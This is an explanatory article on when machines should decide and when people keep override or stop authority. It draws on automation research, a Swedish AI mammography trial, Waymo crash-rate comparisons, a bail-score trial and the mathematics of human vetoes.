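# When a machine should decide and when people keep the power to override it: allocating authority in high-risk tasks

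## Who decides: the basic terms and the two-part rule

Machines now make, or help make, decisions about medical treatment, bail, credit, welfare payments and the control of aircraft. Allocating authority means settling which decisions a machine may make alone, which it may only advise on, and who may reverse its decisions or switch it off. Engineers and psychologists have worked on this problem since the mid-twentieth century, first in aviation and industrial control and later in medicine, law and artificial intelligence (AI).

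The US state of Utah has begun to pilot a kind of computer system that renews prescriptions. Suppose a woman with high blood pressure asks such a system for another three months of tablets. It reads her record, checks the dose against her last blood test and her other medicines, and sends the renewal to her pharmacy. If it makes a mistake, she is the one who suffers. If the same system handles every such renewal in the state, most of its mistakes will still be scattered, each with its own patient and its own cause. But a single wrong entry in its dosing table would affect everyone who takes that drug, perhaps on the same day. A single fault that produces wrong outcomes in many cases at once is a shared error.

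A two-part rule for dividing authority favours the machine in tasks that affect individuals, provided tests show that it does better than people. Where a failure could harm a wider population, the rule keeps a human override.

Both halves of the rule can apply to one system. Suppose doctors get ten renewals in every thousand wrong and the system gets five. Over a million renewals, the doctors would make 10,000 mistakes and the system 5,000. If a faulty dosing entry also affected 3,000 patients in one week, the system's total would rise to 8,000, still fewer than the doctors'. Someone who only counts errors would therefore leave the system running, but anyone who had to find hospital beds for 3,000 people that week would want a way to stop it. The rule is meant to satisfy both, though there is evidence against each half.

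### The terms

In decision support, a system gives a recommendation, score or warning to a person, who makes the decision. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case first. The same program can do either. For example, a program for prescription renewals supports a decision when a doctor reads its suggestion and signs, and makes an automated one when the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy. Deferral falls between the two. It is a rule by which the machine passes selected cases to a person, such as those of patients whose blood tests are out of date.

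In a case override, a person replaces the machine's answer in one case, as when a doctor cancels one patient's prescription renewal. Stop authority is the power to halt, restrict or withdraw the whole system, such as by suspending all renewals of one drug. An evaluator is a person or body that checks a system's outputs or record and can withhold or withdraw permission to use it. A state medical board could fill that role without seeing patients. The "human override" in the second half of the rule might mean a case override or stop authority, so people who agree on the rule may have different powers in mind.

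The phrase "human in the loop" also has several meanings. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements that it commonly covers. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene in time. Machine-learning engineers also use the phrase for people who label training data or correct a model's outputs, often before the model is in use. Saxton's main example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that the US Navy has had at sea since 1980. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles with no human input, because a crew would have two or three seconds to react. The crew still switches the gun on and off, so they have stop authority, but they have no case override while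 it is in automatic mode.

### Who does the task better: Fitts and Meehl

The first half of the rule comes from an old idea in engineering psychology. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of air traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors listed eleven ways in which either people or machines were better. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and using judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

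Fitts's group wrote that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and they doubted that people could monitor a complex automatic system and take over when it failed. They suggested that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. Many engineers later used the group's list less cautiously, as a procedure for giving each function to whichever side, human or machine, does it better.

Part of the Fitts list is out of date. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, noted that machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and that computers already beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces. AI can now do much more of what the list assigned to humans.

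Other critics attacked the comparison itself. As de Winter and Dodou recount, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that if engineers can describe a person in the same terms as a machine, they can replace that person with a machine. Fitts, who called the list-making "trivial and somewhat misleading", had seen the difficulty a year earlier. He reasoned that anyone who understood how a person performs a function would have a mathematical model of it, and could in principle build a device to do it as well or better. On this view, the human column listed the functions that psychologists had not yet explained.

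In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) raised the objection that matters most for the two-part rule. The title plays on the list's nickname, "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that a task cannot pass between people and machines without changing the rest of the work, because automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines. When a doctor hands renewals to a machine, the visit at which the doctor used to notice a patient's swollen ankles may disappear, and the doctor now has to read the system's alerts. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

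De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine does it better. Theories of human-machine teamwork give no explicit answer about whether to automate a given function. This defence is fair when the choice is whether to automate at all, but it helps less with the second half of the rule, which depends on what people can still do once the machine is in use. The two-part rule improves on Fitts in one respect, by replacing a fixed list with a test, so that progress in machines changes the answer without making the rule obsolete.

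The American psychologist Paul Meehl supplied the model for such a test in 1954. His book compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts informally; in the statistical method, a formula or table combines them. In all of the roughly twenty comparative studies then available, the formula did at least as well as the clinician, even though the clinician had extra information in several of them. Some critics objected that the contest between expert and formula was not a real problem. The review *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) finds Meehl's reply persuasive.

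Later studies mostly went the same way. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface in which Meehl reported that no more than 5 percent of 136 studies favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average than clinicians. The formula was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half it had no substantial lead. A formula that ties with an expert may still be worth using because it is cheaper, but it doesn't meet the first half of the rule, which requires the machine to do better.

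Meehl's comparison is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It compares ways of combining facts, which people may still have to gather. Meehl allowed for "broken leg" cases, in which a person knows a rare and decisive fact that the formula omits. Average accuracy across separate individuals does not show whether errors occur one at a time or all at once, so this literature is relevant to the first half of the rule but hardly to the second.

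### From advice to full automation

Fitts and Meehl compared people with machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described how an operator and a computer can share a task. They studied the remote control of undersea vehicles that search for and recover objects, and distinguished ten levels of automation, which the prescription system can illustrate.

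| Level | What happens to the renewal | The doctor's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The doctor decides, and the system only transmits the order. | Decides alone |
| 2 | The system helps by listing options: renew, change the dose, stop, or call the patient in. | Decides with advice |
| 3 | The system lists options and suggests one. | Decides with advice |
| 4 | The system selects one action, which the doctor may carry out or ignore. | Decides with advice |
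| 5 | The system selects an action and carries it out if the doctor approves. | Approves |
| 6 | The system selects an action and tells the doctor in time to stop it. | Can veto |
| 7 | The system acts and always tells the doctor afterwards. | Learns of it later |
| 8 | The system acts and tells the doctor only on request. | Must ask |
| 9 | The system acts and tells the doctor only if its program selects the case for a report. | May never know |
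| 10 | The system determines whether to act at all, and whether to report it. | None |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the doctor doesn't respond. If the doctor is busy or asleep, the patient gets no tablets at level 5, but at level 6 the tablets go out. The doctor is "in the loop" at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6. From level 7 upward, the doctor can at best repair a decision that has already taken effect.

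Later researchers found a single scale too coarse. De Winter and Dodou describe work that assigns separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The prescription system might collect laboratory results without supervision but operate at level 3 for the decision, leaving it to the doctor. Other researchers objected to any fixed level, since control can shift between person and machine as the person's workload changes.

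Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, instead reduced the scale to four degrees: the person alone, the person with the machine's help, the machine with the person's help, and the machine alone. In about a thousand survey responses on 100 tasks, the most common choice was for the person to lead with the machine assisting, and no task had an average preference for full automation. The results are weak evidence about any particular task, because each version of the survey had only about five answers per task and agreement among respondents was low. The survey also measured what people want, which may differ from what works.

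Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe one decision at a time. A doctor at level 6 can stop this woman's renewal but may have no way to suspend the system across the state. That power may belong to an official who never sees individual renewals.

### What automation leaves to people

A right to intervene is of little use to someone who can no longer do the task. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where automatic controls handled normal operation and an operator had to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable still leave them all the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support.

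Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner when a fault calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the state of the process. People who ran plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this. Operators also cannot keep close watch until an alarm sounds, because even highly motivated people cannot sustain effective visual attention to a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour.

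Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the two disagree, it is unclear whose answer should stand. The computer may also work too fast, and weigh too many factors, for anyone to verify its decisions as they happen, so a person can judge only whether the results look acceptable overall. This is a much stronger argument against having a doctor check every renewal than against having an evaluator study the record of thousands of renewals afterward.

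Bainbridge's remedies included better alarms, a short period of manual control in each shift, and practice on simulators. The most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge argued that giving people and machines the tasks each does best was "no longer sufficient", because this ignored how people would keep up their skill and motivation.

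De Winter and Dodou dispute the novelty of these ironies, since Fitts's group had already warned about lost skills and about people taking over without knowing the current situation. This dispute over credit does not affect the argument itself. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and written procedures, which specialists use to limit variation in what people do, even though few of these measures would work if people could not vary their actions. It is less certain how well Bainbridge's argument applies to prescriptions. Plant operators may have seconds or minutes to act, while a doctor may have a day, and Bainbridge granted that people free of time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". But extra time does not restore a lost skill or settle whose answer should stand.

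### What the rule leaves open

Whether a system is "better than people" depends on which people it is compared with. The prescription system might perform better than a hurried family doctor but worse than a specialist, or than a doctor who uses the system as an adviser. For a patient who would otherwise wait two months for an appointment, the alternative may be no doctor. The answer also depends on how performance is measured, because a system that makes fewer mistakes overall may make more fatal ones.

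Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk and complexity. They would keep strict human oversight of medication dispensing, a simple but dangerous task, because a person may catch rare and serious errors even where the machine is better on average. The two-part rule would instead let the machine decide the individual patient's case when it performs better. Yet Afroogh and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which adding a person made the results worse when the machine was better alone.

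Whether an override helps depends on who holds it and how that person uses it. If all mistakes are equally harmful, a doctor's overrides improve outcomes only when the machine is wrong more often than right in the cases where the doctor overrules it. This condition is called human correction. A doctor with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, may have the power to override but hardly ever use it. The patient, the pharmacist and the state regulator each know different things, and each could hold a different power.

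It is just as unsettled whether an override should apply to single decisions or to the whole system. If doctors could only cancel single renewals, they would have to notice the mistake caused by the faulty dosing entry 3,000 times. Suspending the whole system would stop the errors at once, but it would also cut off every patient whose renewals were correct.

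## Testing whether the machine does the task better

Applying the first half of the rule to a task requires evidence that the machine does it better than people do. A high score is not enough, because the machine may have faced easier cases than people do, or its developers may have graded it against the same experts it has to beat.

### What a fair comparison needs

A state that wanted to test the system for prescription renewals could randomly assign requests to three groups. Doctors would decide alone in the first, the system would decide alone in the second, and doctors would decide after seeing the system's recommendation in the third. Comparing the first two groups would show whether automation helps. Comparing the third with the second would show whether a doctor's check adds anything. The first two groups alone can't show this, because doctors who see the recommendation may accept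 the system's mistakes and overrule its correct answers.

Random assignment also gives each arm the same mix of cases. Without it, a difference in the mix can make the worse decision-maker look better. Suppose the clinic sends mostly routine renewals to the system. The system gets 4 in a thousand routine cases and 60 in a thousand complicated cases wrong, while the doctors get 2 and 40 wrong. If 95 percent of the system's cases are routine but only half of the doctors' are, the system's overall error rate is about 7 in a thousand and the doctors' is 21, even though the system is worse at both kinds of case.

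The state should score each decision by what happened to the patient. Scoring a machine by how often it agrees with experts is quicker, but it can't show that a machine is better than the experts, because the machine loses a point whenever it is right and they are wrong, and gains one whenever it repeats their mistake.

An average can also hide a group that the machine serves badly. In the first section's example, the system got five renewals in a thousand wrong and the doctors got ten wrong. Suppose one patient in twenty has kidney disease. The system could get 40 in a thousand of those patients' renewals wrong, twice the doctors' rate for them, and still average five overall if it got about three in a thousand wrong for everyone else. Researchers therefore report results by subgroup, although the results for small subgroups are unreliable.

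### Better, or merely no worse: the Swedish mammography trial

Researchers also have to decide whether to test that the machine performs better than people or only that it isn't much worse. The second kind of test is called a non-inferiority trial. Before it begins, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss of performance they would accept, usually in return for another benefit such as lower cost. The machine passes if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin.

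The largest recent example is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and radiologists are in short supply. The trial tested a way to use less of their time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes how software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

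*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a normal scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scan. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and the women who have them had been reassured by a normal scan. Counting them takes years of follow-up, but it measures how well screening serves its purpose of finding cancer early.

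The margin was 20 percent, so the researchers had to show that the true rate of interval cancers with AI was less than 1.20 times the rate without it. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. Because chance affects these counts, they also calculated a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true ratio, which ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole range is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed.

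The trial passed narrowly. The same data would have failed with a margin of 15 percent, which is why researchers have to commit to a margin before they see any results. The range also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, even though the AI group had 82 and the other group had 93.

A margin of 20 percent here means accepting up to one additional missed cancer for roughly every 2,800 women screened. Whether saving radiologists' time justifies that is a question of values that can't be settled with statistics. If each new system only had to come within 20 percent of the one before, the margins could also compound, and three approvals in a row could raise the rate of missed cancers by 73 percent.

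AI support did better on sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 percent in both groups. The gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. A program can raise its sensitivity by finding slow tumours that would never have caused harm. Interval cancer counts partly guard against being misled by this, because they include only cancers that screening missed and that surfaced anyway. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, though Gommers and colleagues present those counts only as description.

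Radiologists did all this with 44 percent less reading work, but every scan was still read by at least one of them. MASAI therefore compared radiologists with and without the software's help, and had no arm in which the software worked alone. A health service short of staff might want to let the software clear low-risk scans by itself, but the trial provides no direct evidence about that. It also doesn't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking them. The trial is strong evidence for using software to support radiologists' decisions and reduce their workload, but it doesn't establish that the decision should be automated.

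### Driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, come closer to a test of the machine alone, though remote workers can give a car information in unusual situations. Journeys are not randomly assigned to robots and human drivers, so researchers have to compare crash rates and adjust for differences between the journeys.

Waymo (2026) estimated in September that its cars had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, driven up to the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

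The estimate of 841 prevented crashes is the difference between the roughly 1,000 expected at the human crash rate and the roughly 180 that happened, so its accuracy depends on that rate. Waymo raises the human rate to account for injury crashes that drivers never report to the police, about a third of the total, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

The company has an interest in the answer, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published one in July. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers the years 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that operators of automated cars had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, while ordinary drivers leave more than half of all crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers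 read the written accounts of 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. One fewer crash would have put Waymo at about half the human rate, and by a standard calculation, two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, against 3.25 for human drivers. The early Austin result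 is therefore weak evidence against the cars, but it shows how unreliable a city's results are in the first months of a service, when officials most want them.

The two comparisons agree about which side is safer but differ greatly over how dangerous human drivers are.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
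| Crashes in the main comparison | Those with a reported injury | Those a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Waymo cars, per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes by human drivers in San Francisco, per million miles | 6.71 | 1.27 |

The last row gives two estimates of the same benchmark, one five times the other. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense streets where its taxis work, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive. Waymo's choice matches the driving better, but it also makes the cars look better. The cars still do better than the less favourable benchmark of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, since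 by Waymo's own count they had about half that rate in San Francisco, 0.67.

Other differences between Waymo's driving and human driving are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, and nobody had the mileage data to adjust for this. Quartz (2026) reports a similar objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated.

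Some of the most important questions can't be answered yet. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. It also pools results from many versions of its software, so the record reflects past versions better than the current one. Data on specific types of crashes are limited too. Teoh and colleagues found slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile for Waymo than for people, but based this on only three crashes. Waymo's later and larger count shows 86 percent fewer crashes that injured cyclists than for people.

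Both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Other companies publish little or none of theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record is not evidence that a competitor's cars are safe. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said current data could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

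A crash rate also leaves out harm that involves no crash. SFist's *As Waymo works to solve problems, it creates new ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which San Francisco residents described close calls between Waymo cars and pedestrians, schoolchildren and wheelchair users, and city officials said that police often have to help stalled taxis. When a Waymo car stops in the road, the company's figures include the incident only if another vehicle then hits the car. Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, based on their experience at the ride-hailing company Lyft, that preventing crashes and keeping passengers safe are separate disciplines, and that the industry measures only crashes.

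These complaints about what the comparison covers are fair, but they don't show that people do better on the missing measures. Human drivers also have close calls and block bicycle lanes, and nobody counts those either. The complaints also don't cast doubt on the crash figures. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and judged that its cars probably could not have prevented most of them. Waymo therefore meets the first half of the rule on crashes and injuries in the places where it has driven.

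### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Outcomes are harder to measure in courts than on roads, where crashes can be counted. When a judge sets bail that a defendant can't pay, the defendant stays in jail, and nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be seen. It makes a naive test of judges against algorithms nearly worthless, since a researcher can count the released people who were arrested again but not the jailed people who would have caused no trouble.

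*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gets around part of the problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release someone on a promise to return or to require cash bail. For every case, a computer calculated a risk score from the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history, and recommended one of the two options. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

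Suppose each half contains 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge releases 700, of whom 150 commit a new crime and 550 do not. With the score, the judge releases 680, of whom 140 commit a new crime and 540 do not. The score has prevented ten mistaken releases. But because the cases were divided at random, each half should contain about the same number of people who would not commit a new crime if released. If the judge released ten fewer of them, ten more must have faced bail unnecessarily, so the score has not reduced the total number of mistakes. We can conclude this even though nobody knows how many unnecessary bail orders there were in either half.

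The published analysis of the real trial covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it, but they did not improve. Chance could explain the changes in both mistaken releases and unnecessary bail orders, and the results were similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

The trial had no arm in which the score decided alone, but the researchers could still estimate a range for how well it would have done. When the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, the researchers knew what that person did next. The outcome was missing only when the judge set bail and the score recommended release. When the two disagreed, the score was usually harsher, so the outcome was known in most disagreements, and the remaining uncertainty was small enough to allow some conclusions.

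Used alone, the score would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. It showed no clear advantage or disadvantage on mistaken releases. Whether it was worse overall therefore depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the total loss as

loss = share of mistaken releases + *w* × share of unnecessary bail orders,

where *w* is the harm of an unnecessary bail order relative to that of a mistaken release. The judge was clearly better if *w* was at least 1.78. At lower values the data could not separate the two, and at no value between 0.01 and 100 was the score clearly better. For non-white defendants, the score alone also made more mistakes in total when both kinds counted equally.

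The researchers also gave Llama3, an open language model, the facts used to calculate the score and asked it to decide. It too would have imposed far more unnecessary bail than the judge, in every subgroup. Much stronger models have since replaced Llama3. A judge with the defendant in the courtroom also has information that neither the model nor the score had. The analysis used interim data from one county, covering about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

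Even so, the study counts against a general presumption that a formula beats an expert. Meehl's followers found that formulas usually do at least as well as experts, but here a formula of the kind they recommended did worse than the judge on one kind of mistake and not clearly better on the other. Under the two-part rule, Dane County has no case for giving bail decisions to this score.

### Which people the machine has to beat

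Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the area, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The company says it does this to measure its effect on the roads as they are. Teoh and colleagues also think the comparison is legitimate, but they warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a system "safe", because the average driver drives much less safely than a person could.

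A stricter standard would compare the machine with a careful and competent driver. Waymo does this in some of its other research, using a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. To match Waymo in the IIHS study, however, they would have to avoid more than two-thirds of the average driver's crashes. Some probably do, and for them a driverless taxi may be no safer than their own driving. The age of people's cars seems to explain little of Waymo's lead. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

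Some advocates of driverless cars think the public demands far too much. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) blames the slow adoption of the cars partly on the illusion that we are all above-average drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complained that people have expected the cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. Adkins is right that perfection is the wrong test, since people are hurt or killed every year we wait for it. But a passenger who is a careful driver can reasonably expect the car to be safer than the average human driver.

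In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's federal transport ministry published twenty rules for automated and connected driving. One of them holds that the state can justify licensing automated systems only if they promise to cause less harm than human driving, a condition the commission called "a positive balance of risks". The commission did not think the unavoidable risk that remained should keep the technology off the roads if the balance was positive.

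The German test is stricter than non-inferiority, because a system that only matched people would fail it. Passing is still only a minimum, since a system that passes may be unacceptable for other reasons, and the same rule puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian calculation. But the balance adds up harm across everyone on the road, so it can be positive even when some people, such as cyclists, are worse off. The phrase "human driving" also doesn't specify which humans. A regulator could use San Francisco's two benchmarks to make the same car look either 90 percent or about 50 percent safer than people without misreporting any crashes.

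The most defensible standard for deciding whether to use a machine is the best alternative that the affected person could actually get. For someone leaving a bar at two in the morning, that might be a human taxi driver, so comparing the robotaxi with drunk drivers would be too lenient a test. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with taxi drivers across a wide range of crashes, which is a serious gap because the company competes with them. The alternative might also be a bus, or staying at home. Teoh and colleagues point out that if cheap robotaxis increase traffic, the extra miles could cancel some or all of the safety benefit. At Waymo's reported injury rate, though, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose.

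Unfortunately, a machine can meet this standard most easily where human services are worst. A county with a harsh or careless judge might approve a risk score that Dane County should reject, and a health authority that had let its clinics decline could approve a mediocre system because its patients had nothing better. In such places, the careful expert is a useful second benchmark. This comparison shows how much people are losing compared with good human service, and whether the authority should improve the service instead of replacing it.

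The best alternative also changes as machines spread. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening, so a developer who wants software to clear scans alone should now have to beat radiologists working with AI, who caught about 80 percent of cancers in the trial, rather than pairs of radiologists working without it, who caught about 74 percent.

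## What a human veto adds or costs in a single case

A machine that has beaten people in a fair test might do even better if a person checked its answers, or it might do worse. Only the cases in which the person rejects the machine's answer make a difference. When the doctor who oversees the prescription system agrees with it, the patient gets what the system would have sent anyway. A veto gains a correct decision when the doctor replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and loses one when the doctor replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The effect of the veto on accuracy is therefore

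change in correct decisions = wrong answers put right − right answers spoiled.

Suppose that the system gets five renewals in a thousand wrong, as in the earlier example, and that all its mistakes are renewals it should have refused. A doctor who blocks 40 of the 50 mistakes in 10,000 renewals is doing very well. But if the same doctor also blocks 1 percent of the sound renewals, about 100 patients go without tablets they should have had. Adding the 10 bad renewals the doctor missed gives about 110 mistakes, compared with 50 for the system alone. To avoid increasing the total, the doctor could block at most 40 of the 9,950 sound renewals, or about 0.4 percent.

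It gets harder for a doctor's veto to help as the machine improves. If a new version made only five mistakes in 10,000 renewals and the doctor caught four of them, five wrongful vetoes would leave more errors than the machine would make alone. A doctor whose vetoes improved last year's results may therefore make this year's worse, despite being just as skilled.

### The human correction condition

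In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. They considered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a fracture. The person answers first, sees the machine's answer, and then makes the final decision.

The paper's main theorem assumes that when the person and the machine agree, the final decision follows their shared answer. The pair then does better than either alone if and only if two conditions hold. The first, human correction, is that when the person overrides the machine, the machine is wrong more often than right. The second, algorithmic correction, is that when the person gives way to the machine, the person was wrong more often than right.

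The pair's decisions differ from the machine's only where the person overrides it, so the pair outperforms the machine exactly when human correction holds. The pair's decisions differ from the person's first answers only where the person switches to the machine's answer, so the pair outperforms the person exactly when algorithmic correction holds.

If the machine is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because a pair that beats the machine must also beat the person. This is the relevant case for the first half of the two-part rule. If the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough.

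Campagner and colleagues applied the theorem to seven medical studies, two of which show how differently a veto can turn out.

| | Heart traces (ECG) | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Person prevailed and was right | 71 | 954 |
| Person prevailed and was wrong | 102 | 251 |
| Person gave way and the machine was right | 71 | 827 |
| Person gave way and the machine was wrong | 12 | 540 |
| Accuracy of the person alone | 59% | 77% |
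| Accuracy of the machine alone | 70% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 66% | 80% |

In the ECG study, 21 medical professionals at a hospital in Siena classified heartbeat patterns with advice from a simulated AI system. They overrode it correctly 71 times and incorrectly 102 times, a net loss of 31 correct decisions out of 840. This lowered accuracy from the machine's 70 percent to 66 percent. The advice still helped the doctors, whose accuracy without it was 59 percent. A hospital that only compared its doctors with and without the software would have seen an improvement and missed that the software was more accurate alone.

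In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips with the help of a real AI tool. When they overruled the tool, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times, and together they and the tool were more accurate than either alone. Since the endoscopists were more accurate than the tool, human correction alone would not have guaranteed this. They also had to gain by deferring to the tool, and they did, with 827 correct deferrals against 540 wrong ones. Sometimes they abandoned an answer that they and the tool shared, which the theorem's premise excludes. But this helped more often than it hurt (245 times against 173), and Campagner and colleagues prove that the two correction conditions are still sufficient in that case.

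In three of the seven studies, people and the machine together were more accurate than either alone. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the people, and their corrections didn't improve on it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. The ECG counts don't seem to fit that explanation, because the doctors kept their own answer in 173 of the 256 decisions where they disagreed with the machine. They were somewhat selective, keeping 86 percent of their right answers and 59 percent of their wrong ones. But the machine was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements, so the doctors had many more wrong answers to keep. The endoscopists kept 64 percent of their right answers and only 23 percent of their wrong ones. At those rates, the ECG doctors would have overruled the machine correctly about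 53 times and wrongly about 40 times, which would have improved on the machine's accuracy.

The ECG result comes from only 20 heart traces, so a few unusual ones could have changed it. In both studies, the doctors committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. This makes it possible to count vetoes, but it may have made the doctors more attached to their first answer than they would be in a clinic where the machine's advice is on the screen from the start.

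### When some mistakes do more harm

Human correction gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes rarely do equal harm. The doctor who blocked 40 dangerous renewals and 100 sound ones made the decisions less accurate. But a patient whose sound renewal is blocked may only have to phone the clinic, while a patient with the wrong dose may end up in hospital. If a dangerous renewal does *k* times as much harm as a needless delay, the doctor's vetoes prevent 40*k* units of harm and cause 100, so they reduce harm overall when *k* is greater than 2.5.

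In general, a veto of this kind reduces harm when more than 1 in (1 + *k*) vetoes are right, where *k* is the harm from the machine's mistake divided by the harm from the person's. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, more than half of the vetoes must be right, as with human correction. If the machine's mistake is nine times as harmful, more than one in ten must be right.

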